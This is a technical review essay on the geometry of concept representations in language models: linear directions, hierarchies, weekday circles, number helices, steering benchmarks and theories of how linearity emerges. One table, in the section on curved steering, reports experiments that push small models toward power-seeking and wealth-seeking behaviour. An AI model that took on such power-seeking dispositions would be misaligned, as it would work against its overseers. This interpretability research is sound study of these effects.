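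In the other, better control, the researchers estimated each concept from its own random 70% of the words, so the child's words were no longer all among the parent's. The cosines stayed close to zero for the real word vectors but moved to about −0.2 for shuffled ones, so nested word lists can't be the whole explanation. However, this result may not be independent of the earlier finding that held-out animal words score close to 1 on the animal vector. If held-out mammal words also score close to 1 on it, "mammal" minus "animal" will automatically be nearly orthogonal to "animal".

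The similarity between siblings is more convincing evidence that the model's word vectors reflect the hierarchy. The word lists for "mammal" and "bird" don't overlap, so their vectors can't be similar because one list contains the other. The similarity also disappeared when Park and colleagues shuffled the word vectors.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) predicts from word statistics that the strongest principal components will separate the broadest branches of a hierarchy, and later components will separate the finer ones. The paper finds this pattern in both older word vectors and language models, and concludes that the hierarchy is real but needn't come from orthogonal concept directions.

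Park and colleagues' method covers only single tokens, so it can't represent the fact that Babe Ruth, whose name is more than one token, was a baseball player. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that handles multi-token names in the middle layers.

### Which shape works best for steering?

*MaxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compares shapes by what a model writes when steered with each one. Under its criteria, a representation of "animal", for example, should be complete, covering every kind of animal and not just mammals, and exclusive, producing nothing but animals.

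Their benchmark covers animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days of the week and years. For each item, GPT-5 wrote 100 sentences that end with its name, such as "The country that contains the Great Pyramid of Giza is Egypt". They removed the name and recorded one layer's activations at the last remaining token in each of four models: Gemma-3-1B, Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-4B. They held back some items, or a whole category such as reptiles, to test whether a method also works on items it wasn't fitted to.

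Ten methods then used the activations to find a direction, an affine subspace or another shape. An affine subspace has the form:

{Lq + b}

The columns of L are the directions in which you can move, q says how far to move along each, and the offset b is the average activation for the concept. To test a shape, the researchers drew 30 random points s from it for each of five unrelated prompts and mixed each point into the model's activation h:

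h′ = (1 − α)h + αs

Another language model gave the answers separate scores from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, being fluent and following the prompt. A fourth score measured the diversity of individual items and of categories. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four, which a single low score reduces more than it would an ordinary average. For example, three scores of 2 and one of 0.5 have a harmonic mean of 1.14 and an ordinary average of 1.63.

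On Gemma-3-1B, the five affine methods averaged between 1.54 and 1.59 across all concepts. A single direction, computed as the difference between average activations with and without the concept, scored 1.04. Another single-direction method scored 0.68, and a set of directions from a sparse autoencoder scored 0.99.

Appapogu and colleagues conclude that concepts with many values benefit from subspaces, but their results suggest that a subspace's location matters more than its number of directions. The affine methods' scores changed little as the number of directions rose from 1 to 16, but were much worse when the offset was set to zero. A single line in the right place may therefore do nearly as well as a large subspace. Even points scattered in every direction around the average activation scored 1.39 on Gemma-3-1B, but they did much worse on the other three models.

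The comparison also seems unfair to single directions. The researchers drew the distances along each direction from a bell curve centered on zero, so if the line passes through the origin, about half of the points lie on the side away from the concept. People who steer with one direction normally choose its sign and add it to the activation. Appapogu and colleagues tried adding the vectors and found that the model kept naming the same few items, so a single direction may still be incomplete. But in the main test, the single direction scored 1.42 for diversity, close to the affine methods' 1.49 to 1.55. The gap was larger for how well the answers expressed the concept, where the single direction scored 0.63 and the affine methods scored at least 1.50.

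On Gemma-3-1B, affine subspaces produced 60 to 72 mentions of animals that weren't in the data, compared with 41 for the difference in averages and 6 for the other single-direction method.

For days of the week, the researchers also fitted a curve through the average activation for each day. The table shows the overall scores on the three larger models.

| Method | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
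|---|---|---|---|
| Single direction (difference in averages) | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.55 |
| Five affine methods | 1.76–1.84 | 1.75–1.81 | 1.70–1.72 |
| Curve through all the days | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Curve with some days withheld | 1.84 | 1.69 | 1.64 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

The curve clearly beat the affine methods on one model, but only when it had data for every day. When some days were missing, as they were for the affine methods, it did no better than the best affine method. It also requires values with a natural order, so the researchers couldn't apply it to animals. On Llama and Qwen, asking the model for the concept beat every steering method.

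These results come from one layer per model and five test prompts, with a language model as judge. They concern steering, so a probe might still need only one direction to detect a concept that an affine subspace steers better.

### When separate directions share a structure

Some sets of directions look like separate features but are built from the same parts. A linear probe for the Othello network needs 64 × 3 = 192 directions, one for each combination of a square and its state ("mine", "yours" or "empty"). The list doesn't show that "mine on A1" and "yours on A1" concern the same square, or that A1 is next to A2.

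Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that makes these connections explicit. It learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each of the three states. It also learns a linear map that turns the network's activation into a matrix B, and then computes a score for each combination:

score(square, state) = rᵀBf

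The three state vectors are the same for every square, and each square vector is the same for every state. (The name comes from the tensor product, which here is the table you get by multiplying every entry of r by every entry of f.)

With 52 numbers for each square and two for each state, the probe was about 99% accurate. It needed 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the separate linear probes. One of the two dimensions for states separated empty squares from occupied ones, and the other separated "mine" from "yours". A plot of the square vectors showed the rows and columns of the board, although the probe was given no information about which squares were neighbors.

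They also used the probe to change squares in the network's internal board. The network's predicted moves then matched the altered board almost perfectly, even after several changes at once. Ordinary linear probes did about as well, so this experiment doesn't favor one description over the other.

The saving in parameters is also less impressive than it looks. Adding the same vector to all three linear probes for a square doesn't change their predictions, so only two directions per square matter, or 128 in total. A tensor-product probe with 64 numbers per square and two per state can reproduce any such set of linear probes, so recovering them almost exactly from a probe with 64 numbers per square is unsurprising. The evidence of shared structure is that 52 numbers were enough and that the square vectors reflected the layout of the board. Both findings come from a small network trained on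 a very regular game.

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, looked for shared structure in how context changes word representations. They put about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept:", and into prompts that emphasized one aspect, such as the word's sensory properties. For each word, they calculated the displacement between prompts by subtracting the activation in the neutral prompt from the activation in the prompt with the added emphasis. If a change of context had a single direction, the displacements for all the words would be parallel.

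The displacements did not all point the same way in any of the 23 models. The first principal component accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variance, and Hu and colleagues conclude that no single direction dominates. But principal components normally describe how displacements differ from their average, and leave out what they have in common. The paper also measured angles, and a typical displacement was about 38 to 50 degrees from the average direction, whereas unrelated directions would be about 90 degrees from it. The average is therefore a useful approximation, which fits Hu and colleagues' view that steering with one vector works but discards meaningful differences between words.

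Some of these differences follow a pattern that recurs across models. The researchers predicted a new word's displacement in one model from a weighted combination of other words' displacements in that model. They took the weights from a second model, based on which words moved in similar ways there. The predictions were significantly better than chance. In four models that the paper reports in detail, displacements of concrete words were closer to the average direction than those of abstract words, with correlations between −0.21 and −0.41. A single vector for "think about its sensory properties" should therefore suit "hammer" better than "justice".

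## Do circles and curves count against linearity?

The shapes compared so far were mostly flat, but language models also place some concepts along curves. The best-known cases are the days of the week, which lie on a circle, and whole numbers, which lie on a helix (a curve like a coiled spring). Neither fits the claim that a concept is a direction. Whether they also count against linearity depends on the definition of "linear".

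### Seven days on a circle

Suppose the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius one, with Monday at 0 degrees. Each day is then 360/7 degrees, or about 51.4 degrees, past the previous day. The last column of the table gives each day's position along the direction from the center to Monday.

| Day | Angle | Position along the Monday direction |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 |
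| Tuesday | 51.4° | 0.62 |
| Wednesday | 102.9° | −0.22 |
| Thursday | 154.3° | −0.90 |
| Friday | 205.7° | −0.90 |
| Saturday | 257.1° | −0.22 |
| Sunday | 308.6° | 0.62 |

Adding days means turning around this circle, and three days is a turn of 154.3 degrees. Friday is at 205.7 degrees, so three days after Friday is at 205.7 + 154.3 = 360 degrees, which is Monday. If the days lay on a straight line, the model would need an extra rule to get from Sunday back to Monday.

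No single direction puts the days of the week in order. Along the Monday direction, Tuesday has the same position as Sunday, and Wednesday has the same position as Saturday. Tilting the direction separates these pairs, but positions along any direction rise over one half of the circle and fall over the other. Monday to Sunday covers more than half the circle, so the seven days can't all be in order.

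There is no "tomorrow" vector either. If adding a vector v turned every day into the next one, adding it seven times would lead from Monday back to Monday. Then 7v would be zero, and so would v.

A linear probe can still detect each day. Monday is at 1.00 along its own direction and the other days are at 0.62 or below, so a cutoff of 0.8 picks it out. The same cutoff works for each of the other six days along its own direction.

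### Do models use the circle?

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reports circles for days of the week and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Joshua Engels and colleagues grouped closely aligned directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time.

Engels and colleagues also needed a way to tell a real two-dimensional feature from two features that happen to share a plane. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that either vary independently, as latitude and longitude roughly do, or never occur together, like two breeds of dog. A circle can't be split in either way, because its coordinates constrain each other. If the first is 1, for example, the second has to be 0. Real activations meet such definitions only approximately, so the researchers scored 1,000 groups from GPT-2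 on how irreducible they were. The groups for days, months and years of the 20th century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. The researchers said it was unclear why they had not found more interpretable features of this kind.

To test whether models use the circles, researchers asked them questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right, although it has the circles too.

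The researchers then fitted a linear map from the activation at the day's name to a point on a circle. They moved that point to a different day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the angle seemed to determine which day the model used.

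### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described how three language models represent numbers. Their best-known formula has nine coordinates for a number a. One is proportional to a itself, and the others are a cosine and a sine for each of four periods, T = 2, 5, 10 and 100:

cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

The first coordinate stretches the circles into a helix and gives numbers a direction that orders them by size, which days don't have.

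For example, suppose the model adds 36 and 47. On the circle with period 10, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees, so 36 is at 216 degrees and 47 is at 252. The angles add up to 468 degrees, which is 108 after removing a full turn, and 108 degrees stands for a last digit of 3. On the circle with period 100, the numbers are at 129.6 and 169.2 degrees, and their sum is at 298.8, which stands for 83. This second circle would be enough by itself if the model could measure angles precisely, but neighboring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart. They are 36 degrees apart on the first circle, so the model can use that one to determine the last digit.

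Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced activations with fitted curves and checked how well the models still added. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, helices and circles did better than the alternatives for most parameter counts. They found weaker evidence in Llama than in GPT-J or Pythia that the model adds by combining angles, and thought Llama probably uses a modified method.

### A circle for months, but ordinary addition

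*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses the month circle to identify the month in a question but finds the answer another way. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

Using distributed alignment search, they found that the model combines the month with the number of months to add at layer 18, at the last token of the question. But they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25.

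They also swapped activations between tasks. Copying the relevant part from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Copying from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum made it output 14 or, oddly, 114. This worked in more than 60% of cases, and the model never answered with a month. Month questions with the same answer, "March", but different sums, 3 and 15, led to different numbers.

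The circles that matter at layer 18 have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, whatever the task. The same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons, compute the sums for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Probes for these circles, trained only on ordinary addition, could also steer the answers about months, although Feucht and colleagues had to make the intervention ten times stronger than the natural signal.

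So Llama calculates with circles for numbers, but not with the one for months. Finding a circle for a concept doesn't show that the model calculates by rotating along it.

### Linear or one-dimensional?

Chris Olah separated two claims in 2024. The first is that every feature has a single dimension. The second, which Olah considered more important, is that features can be added and scaled.

Suppose a French text mentions Monday. Under the second claim, its activation contains a vector for Monday plus a vector for French, and the Monday vector is longer if the text is more strongly about Monday. This can be true even if Monday's vector shares a plane with Tuesday's, so the circle contradicts the first claim but is compatible with the second. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional subspace, and they used a linear map to find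 the circle.

A third case, which Lee and colleagues list, is harder to accommodate. In 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues reported an onion-like code that represents a token's position by the length of a vector instead of its direction.

Here is a simplified version with one dimension. The network remembers two tokens, each of which is A (worth 1) or B (worth 2), by adding the first token's value to a tenth of the second's:

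| Tokens | Stored number |
|---|---|
| A, A | 1.1 |
| A, B | 1.2 |
| B, A | 2.1 |
| B, B | 2.2 |

A cutoff at 1.5 is enough to identify the first token, but no single cutoff works for the second, because the numbers with A in second place (1.1 and 2.1) alternate with those for B (1.2 and 2.2). To recover the second token, a network would have to work out the first, subtract its value and use the remainder.

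Adding still works in this example, since changing the second token from A to B always adds 0.1. Scaling fails, because shrinking the contribution of a B in first position to a tenth of its size produces a B in second position, not a fainter B.

| Case | Does each feature have one dimension? | Do adding and scaling keep their meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| Days and months on a circle | No | Yes, as far as anyone has shown |
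| Numbers on a helix | No, though one coordinate tracks size | Yes, as far as anyone has shown |
| Token positions stored as lengths | Yes, in the simplified example | No, because length stands for position |

The magnitude code is the strongest counterexample to linearity in Olah's sense. Because training produced it, it refutes the claim that all neural networks represent concepts linearly in that sense. But it comes from a small network of an older type, so it's much weaker evidence about the language models that people now steer and probe.

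### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

A circle drawn through the seven points for the days of the week also includes points that nobody observed. Engels and colleagues offered some evidence that these in-between points have a meaning. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Tuesday" moved the activation for Tuesday toward Monday, and "very late on Tuesday" moved it toward Wednesday, as if the circle represented continuous time.

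*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this idea in Llama 3.1 8B. It found the same shifts, but the largest shift from a clock time was 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Nearly all the variation due to clock time (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the circle.

They then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and steered the activation for the day halfway toward a neighboring day. The model's predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. Steering the same distance along a direction for early and late that lies outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.

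The model also didn't seem to use the gaps between days to represent uncertainty. When a prompt changed from "always on Monday" to "sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Wednesday", activations moved about a quarter of the way toward the center of the circle. They stayed near the line from the center to one of the two days and didn't move around the circle toward the other. Gupta and colleagues call these lines spokes.

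In ordinary web text, activations for the same day of the week were widely scattered, and many fell between days. But most of the scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted the activations for all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted this shift, the activations formed seven separate clusters.

Movement along a spoke is close to what Olah's definition predicts, because when Monday is less certain, its vector is shorter but points in the same direction. The circle of days of the week, the best-known counterexample to one-dimensional features, may therefore consist of seven one-dimensional features that share a plane.

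One problem with this description is that adding the vectors for Monday and Wednesday gives a vector that points exactly at Tuesday and is about 1.25 times as long as Tuesday's. A model that represented "Monday or Wednesday" by adding the two vectors at one token would therefore seem to represent Tuesday. Results from Gupta and colleagues' prompts about two candidate days suggest that Llama avoids this by staying near one of them, and so that the days behave more like alternatives than like features that can be freely combined.

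They also steered around the circle in equal steps at layer 2. The model's later activations and its output hardly changed near each day but changed rapidly between days. Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues had earlier reported smooth changes, but they steered at layer 28, close to the output, where few layers remain to turn a gradual change into a sudden one.

The steps are weaker evidence than the results on time and uncertainty. Part of the pattern came from the scores for the day names, and researchers don't yet know how reliably low sensitivity identifies natural activations. Days are also discrete, and Gupta and colleagues did not test concepts that vary continuously, such as color. Kantamneni and Tegmark reported continuity in the curve for numbers.

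### Where the curves may come from

One explanation is that similar things should have similar vectors. In 2025 Alexander Modell, Patrick Rubin-Delanchy and Nick Whiteley developed a theory of representation manifolds, which are curves or curved surfaces on which a model represents a concept's values. Distance along the manifold can then reflect distance between the values. On the weekday circle, the straight-line distances from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday are 0.87, 1.56 and 1.95, but the distances along the circle are in the ratio 1:2:3, which matches the number of days from Monday.

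Dhruva Karkada and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation, tracing the geometry of representations to symmetries in the statistics of the text that models learn from. For example, suppose the rate at which two months appear together depends only on how far apart they are in the year. Then replacing every month with the next one leaves the table of these rates unchanged.

The main patterns in such a table are pairs of waves, a cosine and a sine, that repeat over the year. If the rates fall off smoothly with distance, the strongest pair completes one cycle a year. Month number k then has the coordinates cos(30k°) and sin(30k°), which trace a circle. A program that compresses the table by keeping its strongest patterns will produce this circle without needing to calculate dates.

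Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, showed that this can happen even when every feature has one dimension. They trained a small autoencoder on passages from Wikipedia. Its input was a list of 10,000 zeros and ones that recorded which words a passage contained, so "January" was simply present or absent. The network had to store the list in far fewer dimensions and then rebuild it. If fᵢ says whether word i is present and wᵢ is that word's vector, the rebuilt value is:

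f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σ(wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the sum runs over all the other words. If "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, a positive dot product between their vectors is useful, because the presence of one is evidence for the other. For "Beatles", other words in the passage improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contained the name. Most accounts of superposition instead treat this sum as interference that a network should keep small or filter out.

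With 1,000 dimensions, the vectors for the months formed a circle that matched the correlations in the text. The network also used non-linear filtering for many words, but a linear decoder could recover the months almost perfectly (R² = 0.98).

The circle depended on how many dimensions the network had. In a test with 12 artificial features whose correlations ran in a cycle, the network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions it placed them in opposite pairs, and with 12 it gave each feature its own perpendicular direction. A penalty on large weights made correlation-based arrangements more common, because sharing dimensions takes smaller weights than giving every word a separate vector of full length.

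If language models work like this autoencoder, a circle of months is a side effect of storing twelve correlated features efficiently. That would fit the gaps Gupta and colleagues found between days. This is still a conjecture, because the autoencoder is far simpler than a language model and doesn't predict text.

### When correlations can't be the reason

Prieto and colleagues also describe circles that their explanation doesn't cover. Networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) arrange numbers in circles even though each pair of numbers appears only once in the data, so no two numbers are correlated.

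They trained another network to say where one American city lies relative to another, for instance that Seattle is northwest of Denver. Again each pair appeared only once, yet the network learned a map. A linear probe trained on some cities predicted the coordinates of others with an R² of 0.98.

They call the features in these networks value-coding, because each stores a quantity, such as a latitude or the sine of an angle. A presence-coding feature, such as "this passage contains January", only indicates whether something is present. The networks depend on the value-coding features. Removing everything except the coordinates from the city vectors lowered accuracy only from 97.9% to 93.2%, while removing just the coordinates lowered it to 22.4%. In the addition network, the corresponding figures were 100%, 94.0% and 3.1%.

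This exception doesn't count against linearity, since each coordinate has its own direction and a linear probe can read it. But the exception changes what a point between two others means. On the city map, the point halfway between Seattle and Denver is a real place, but the point halfway between two presence-coding features may mean nothing. Llama's number circles look like value coding because the model calculates with them. Its circle for months could result from correlations, although nobody has shown this directly.

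### Does it help to steer along a curve?

If activations lie along a curve, pushing them in a straight line may give them values that never otherwise occur in the model. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this by adding coordinates that are products of the original ones, which can make a curve flat. For example, the equation of a circle, x² + y² = 1, is linear in x² and y².

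The method, polynomial kernel PCA, keeps the main directions of variance in this larger space. The researchers average the positions there of examples with a behavior and of examples without it, then move an activation along the difference between the two averages. They convert the result back into an ordinary activation, which can only be done approximately, and add back the part of the original that the new coordinates didn't capture. The size and direction of the resulting step depend on where the activation started.

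They compared this with adding the ordinary difference between averages in two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5-mini. For the first four concepts, the table shows the percentage-point increase in the probability of choosing the answer that shows the behavior. For the other four, it shows the increase in a score out of 100 that a language model gave the responses. "Corrigible" means willing to accept correction.

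| Concept | Llama, curved | Llama, straight | Phi, curved | Phi, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigible | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humor | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |

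Curved steering beat straight steering in 10 of the table's 16 comparisons, lost five and tied one, which doesn't support the abstract's claim that it "consistently outperforms" straight steering. It won seven of the eight comparisons on multiple-choice behaviors. On traits in free writing, it won three and lost four, and it did far worse for rudeness in Llama.

The size of the gains is also uncertain. On Phi, straight steering moved the four behaviors by less than three points, so the curved method was compared against a very weak baseline. The largest gain was for corrigibility on Phi, but on Llama the curved method did worse than straight steering for that same concept.

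Raval and colleagues argue that curved steering helps most where activations are strongly curved. In artificial data on spheres, curved and straight steering performed about equally when the curvature was low, but straight steering did much worse when it was high. For the language models, they divided the length of the shortest path along a learned surface by the straight-line distance and took ratios well above 1 as evidence against linearity.

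I don't think those ratios of path length to straight-line distance show this. The paper defines path length in the units of the activations, but straight-line distance in the units of a compressed code. If the activations were five times the code, the ratio would be 5 even on a flat surface. Even a correct measurement of curvature would count only against the one-dimensional claim, since a curved shape such as a circle can still lie in a plane.

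The results for days of the week in Appapogu and colleagues' benchmark are just as mixed. A curve clearly beat the flat methods on only one model.

*Capsule Lens*, by Tang and colleagues, fitted cut-off cones to the regions that concepts occupy. On average, the cones contained 94.3% of new examples of a concept. They also separated concepts better than cones without limits on length, so the length of an activation seems to carry some information about the concept. But a wide cone can contain almost anything, and the paper compared the cones only with other simple shapes, such as balls and boxes, without testing whether a region that bends would fit better.

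For now, the case for curved steering is strongest for a few multiple-choice behaviors in small models. Following a fitted curve doesn't guarantee natural activations either. For example, the point halfway between Monday and Tuesday is on the weekday circle, but Llama's own activations for days don't seem to fall near it.

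## Does training make concepts linear?

In a language model, "queen" minus "king" can be parallel to "woman" minus "man", although nobody programs it to be. The cause could be the statistics of the training text, the training objective, or gradient descent, which changes the model's weights in small steps to lower its loss.

The oldest explanation of linear concepts is for word vectors. In GloVe, the difference between two words' vectors reflects how much more probable a third word is near one than near the other. If "she" is eight times as probable near "queen" as near "king", and eight times as probable near "woman" as near "man", the queen–king and woman–man differences have the same dot product with the vector for "she". If the ratios match for every nearby word, and those words' vectors span the space, the two differences are equal.

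In real text the ratios match only roughly. Because of the rock band Queen, "concert" probably appears more often near "queen" than near "king", but the band has no similar effect on "woman" and "man". Jiang and colleagues point out that several later explanations of word analogies also assume matching ratios.

### From matching odds to parallel differences

Jiang and colleagues extend this argument to language models. In their simplified model, each token stands for one combination of yes-or-no concepts. If the only concepts are royalty and gender, "king" is royal and male, and "woman" is non-royal and female. A text settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender. The probability of the next token depends only on the settled concepts, which may be correlated with the open ones.

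Their first theorem concerns texts that leave gender open. Suppose that after every such text, the trained model gives "queen" against "king" the same odds as "woman" against "man". The log-odds between two words are the dot product of the context embedding and the difference between the words' vectors, so the queen-king and woman-man differences have the same dot product with every one of these context embeddings. The two differences can differ only in directions orthogonal to all these embeddings, and they are parallel once those directions are projected out.

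The odds match if all the concepts are independent, which is unlikely in real text. In history books, for example, the share of men is higher among rulers than among people overall. If concepts depend on one another, the theory gives a weaker result, in which the differences for one concept share a low-dimensional subspace instead of a line.

Once a text settles that the next word refers to a royal, "man" and "woman" both have a true probability of zero, so the data don't determine the odds between them. The theorem still assumes that the model gets these odds "right".

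### A hidden classification problem

The second explanation from Jiang and colleagues concerns texts that determine the next word's gender, and it doesn't depend on matching odds. After a text that requires a female word, "king" should have a probability of zero. A softmax can't output exactly zero, so training can always lower the loss a little more by pushing the scores of "queen" and "king" further apart.

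Let w_F be the embedding of a text that requires a female word, w_M the embedding of one that requires a male word, and v the difference "queen" minus "king". The part of the loss that matters here is:

L = exp(−w_F·v) + exp(w_M·v)

This is the loss for a linear classifier that has to put the two texts on opposite sides of a boundary. An earlier result in optimization theory shows that gradient descent on such a loss gradually turns v toward the maximum-margin direction, which separates the two sides by the widest gap. That direction depends only on the texts, so the difference for every other male–female pair turns toward it too.

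For example, let w_F be (2, 1) and w_M be (−2, 1), and write v as (x, y). The loss becomes:

L = exp(−2x − y) + exp(−2x + y)

For any x, this is smallest when y is 0, and it keeps falling as x grows. Suppose "queen" minus "king" starts at (0, 3) and "woman" minus "man" starts in the opposite direction, at (0, −2). Training shrinks y toward zero in both cases and increases x without limit, so both differences end up pointing along (1, 0).

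Both the example and the theorem keep the context embeddings fixed. Another theorem covers the case where gradient descent trains them together with the word vectors. It assumes that all the vectors start out orthogonal and equal in length, as random vectors in a high-dimensional space nearly are. Training then aligns the word differences with one another and with the difference between the two contexts, so the probe and the steering vector point the same way under the ordinary dot product.

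In simulations with three to seven concepts and random dependencies between them, the word differences for a concept had average cosines of 0.972 to 0.997. The concepts also stayed roughly linear when the model had fewer dimensions than concepts, when some combinations were missing from the data, and when the researchers used Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent.

Jiang and colleagues also tested a real model, LLaMA-2, on sentences from translated books. They subtracted the model's embedding of each French sentence from its embedding of the Spanish version. The average difference aligned better with the word directions for related language pairs than with those for unrelated concepts, but the cosines were much lower than in the simulations.

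The theorems apply only to the last layer, and they isolate one concept's part of the loss from everything else the model has to learn. They also assume that every token reveals the value of every concept, so even "the" would have to indicate a gender. In real text, few words are impossible in a given context. "She is the king of" could appear in a sentence about a pop star, and if "king" has a small but positive probability after "She is the", training stops pushing the scores apart once the model assigns it that probability.

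The explanation may also predict directions for concepts that have none. If contexts that settle a concept were enough to produce a direction, it's unclear why LLaMA-2 had directions for gender and translation but not for the relation between a thing and its part.

### What equal outputs guarantee

Another group of results, called identifiability results, describes what must be true of any model that learns the right output probabilities, however it was trained. They show how far a model's outputs identify its internal representations. The basic result is that if two models of equal width have the same outputs, and their vectors span the whole space, then an invertible linear map relates the two models. This result goes back to work by Geoffrey Roeder and colleagues in 2021.

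Marconato and colleagues removed the requirements about dimensions and spanning. Even if one model has 2,000 dimensions and the other has 4,000, the parts of their representations that affect the output must have the same number of dimensions, and an invertible linear map relates those parts. They call the number of dimensions in that part the model's effective complexity.

*All or None* takes its title from a result about linear properties. If several models have the same output probabilities, a linear probe that uses only the part of the embedding that affects the output can read the model's answer to a question about a text in all of them or in none.

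Real models don't have exactly the same outputs, because none of them fully learns the true distribution of text. Their width limits which distributions they can represent, and the softmax gives a positive probability to every string, even ones nobody would write.

More importantly, the theorem shows only that if one model has linearity, another does too, which leaves open the possibility that none has it. Marconato and colleagues note that their definitions don't require strings to be meaningful, so the difference between two strings of random characters could be parallel to the difference between two others. If the parallel pairs are usually meaningful, the reason is probably regularities in the text people write.

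Two papers go further and relate a model's representation to the process that produced the data. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) studies classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the loss that language models also use. Under its assumptions about how hidden variables generate the data, a network that solves almost any classification task recovers those variables up to a linear transformation. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) treats human-understandable concepts as the hidden variables behind text and concludes that a language model's representation is approximately a linear transformation of the probabilities of those variables given the text (the posterior).

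These results go further in explaining why linearity might arise, but they hold for the variables the theory assumes, which may not be the ones a researcher is interested in. Suppose the hidden variables behind Othello games were whose turn it is and which player owns each disc. If a network recovered both up to a linear transformation, a linear probe could read ownership. But a disc's color is the product of the two variables, so a linear probe for color could still fail, as it did in the Othello network.

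### How a shared direction forms

These results all describe fully trained models. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) worked out what happens during training in a network simple enough to solve exactly.

The network's inputs are squares and circles, each red or blue. Subtracting the average activation for red circles from the average for red squares gives one shape direction, and doing the same for blue shapes gives another. The cosine between the two directions measures how linear the concept of shape is. Yang and colleagues call this cosine "abstraction", a term from neuroscience.

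Each of the four averages is a common center plus or minus a shape vector S, a color vector C and an interaction vector X. The interaction vector has a plus sign for red squares and blue circles, and a minus sign for the other two. The shape direction is therefore 2S + 2X for red shapes and 2S − 2X for blue ones. If S and X are at right angles and ν is the squared length of X divided by that of S, the cosine is:

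cosine = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν)

If X is half as long as S, ν is 0.25 and the cosine is 0.6.

The cosine matters because it predicts how well a probe transfers. Suppose that a probe for shape makes about 2% errors on blue shapes when the two directions are identical. If the probe comes from red shapes alone and the cosine is 0.6, the error rises to about 12%. With a cosine of 0, the probe does no better than guessing. (This assumes that the probe's scores follow a bell curve and that the researcher recenters the cutoff for blue shapes.)

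The raw inputs have their own value of ν, and so do the targets, the outputs that the network has to produce. For a network with L hidden layers and no non-linear functions, the value at the last hidden layer after unlimited training is:

ν_end = ν_input^(1/(L+1)) × ν_target^(L/(L+1))

With one hidden layer, this is the square root of the product of the two. The table gives examples, with ν converted to cosines.

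| Input cosine | Target cosine | End, 1 hidden layer | End, 9 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (shape and color labeled separately) | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | 0 (one unrelated label per combination) | 0.33 | 0.07 |

A deeper network's representations are closer to the geometry of its targets, which makes them more linear if the targets are more linear than the inputs, and less linear if the targets are less so. A network that predicts shape and color as separate labels develops perfectly linear representations even if the inputs aren't linear, so the linearity may come from how the researcher wrote the labels.

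If shape is strong enough relative to the interaction in the inputs and targets together, the cosine rises above its final value during training, then falls. Smaller starting weights make the peak higher. As they approach zero, the peak approaches 1 and the time spent near it grows without limit. With small starting weights, a researcher who stopped training near the peak would find an almost perfect direction that further training would partly undo.

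The exact solution assumes two concepts, four equally large groups, a particular symmetry between them and an output layer that is always optimal for the current activations. Yang and colleagues also analyzed very wide networks with one non-linear hidden layer. If the two shape directions already roughly agree, applying either of the two types of non-linear function they studied can't bring them closer together, and usually moves them apart. With ReLU, the result depends more on the inputs and less on the targets, so even perfect targets don't guarantee a cosine of 1.

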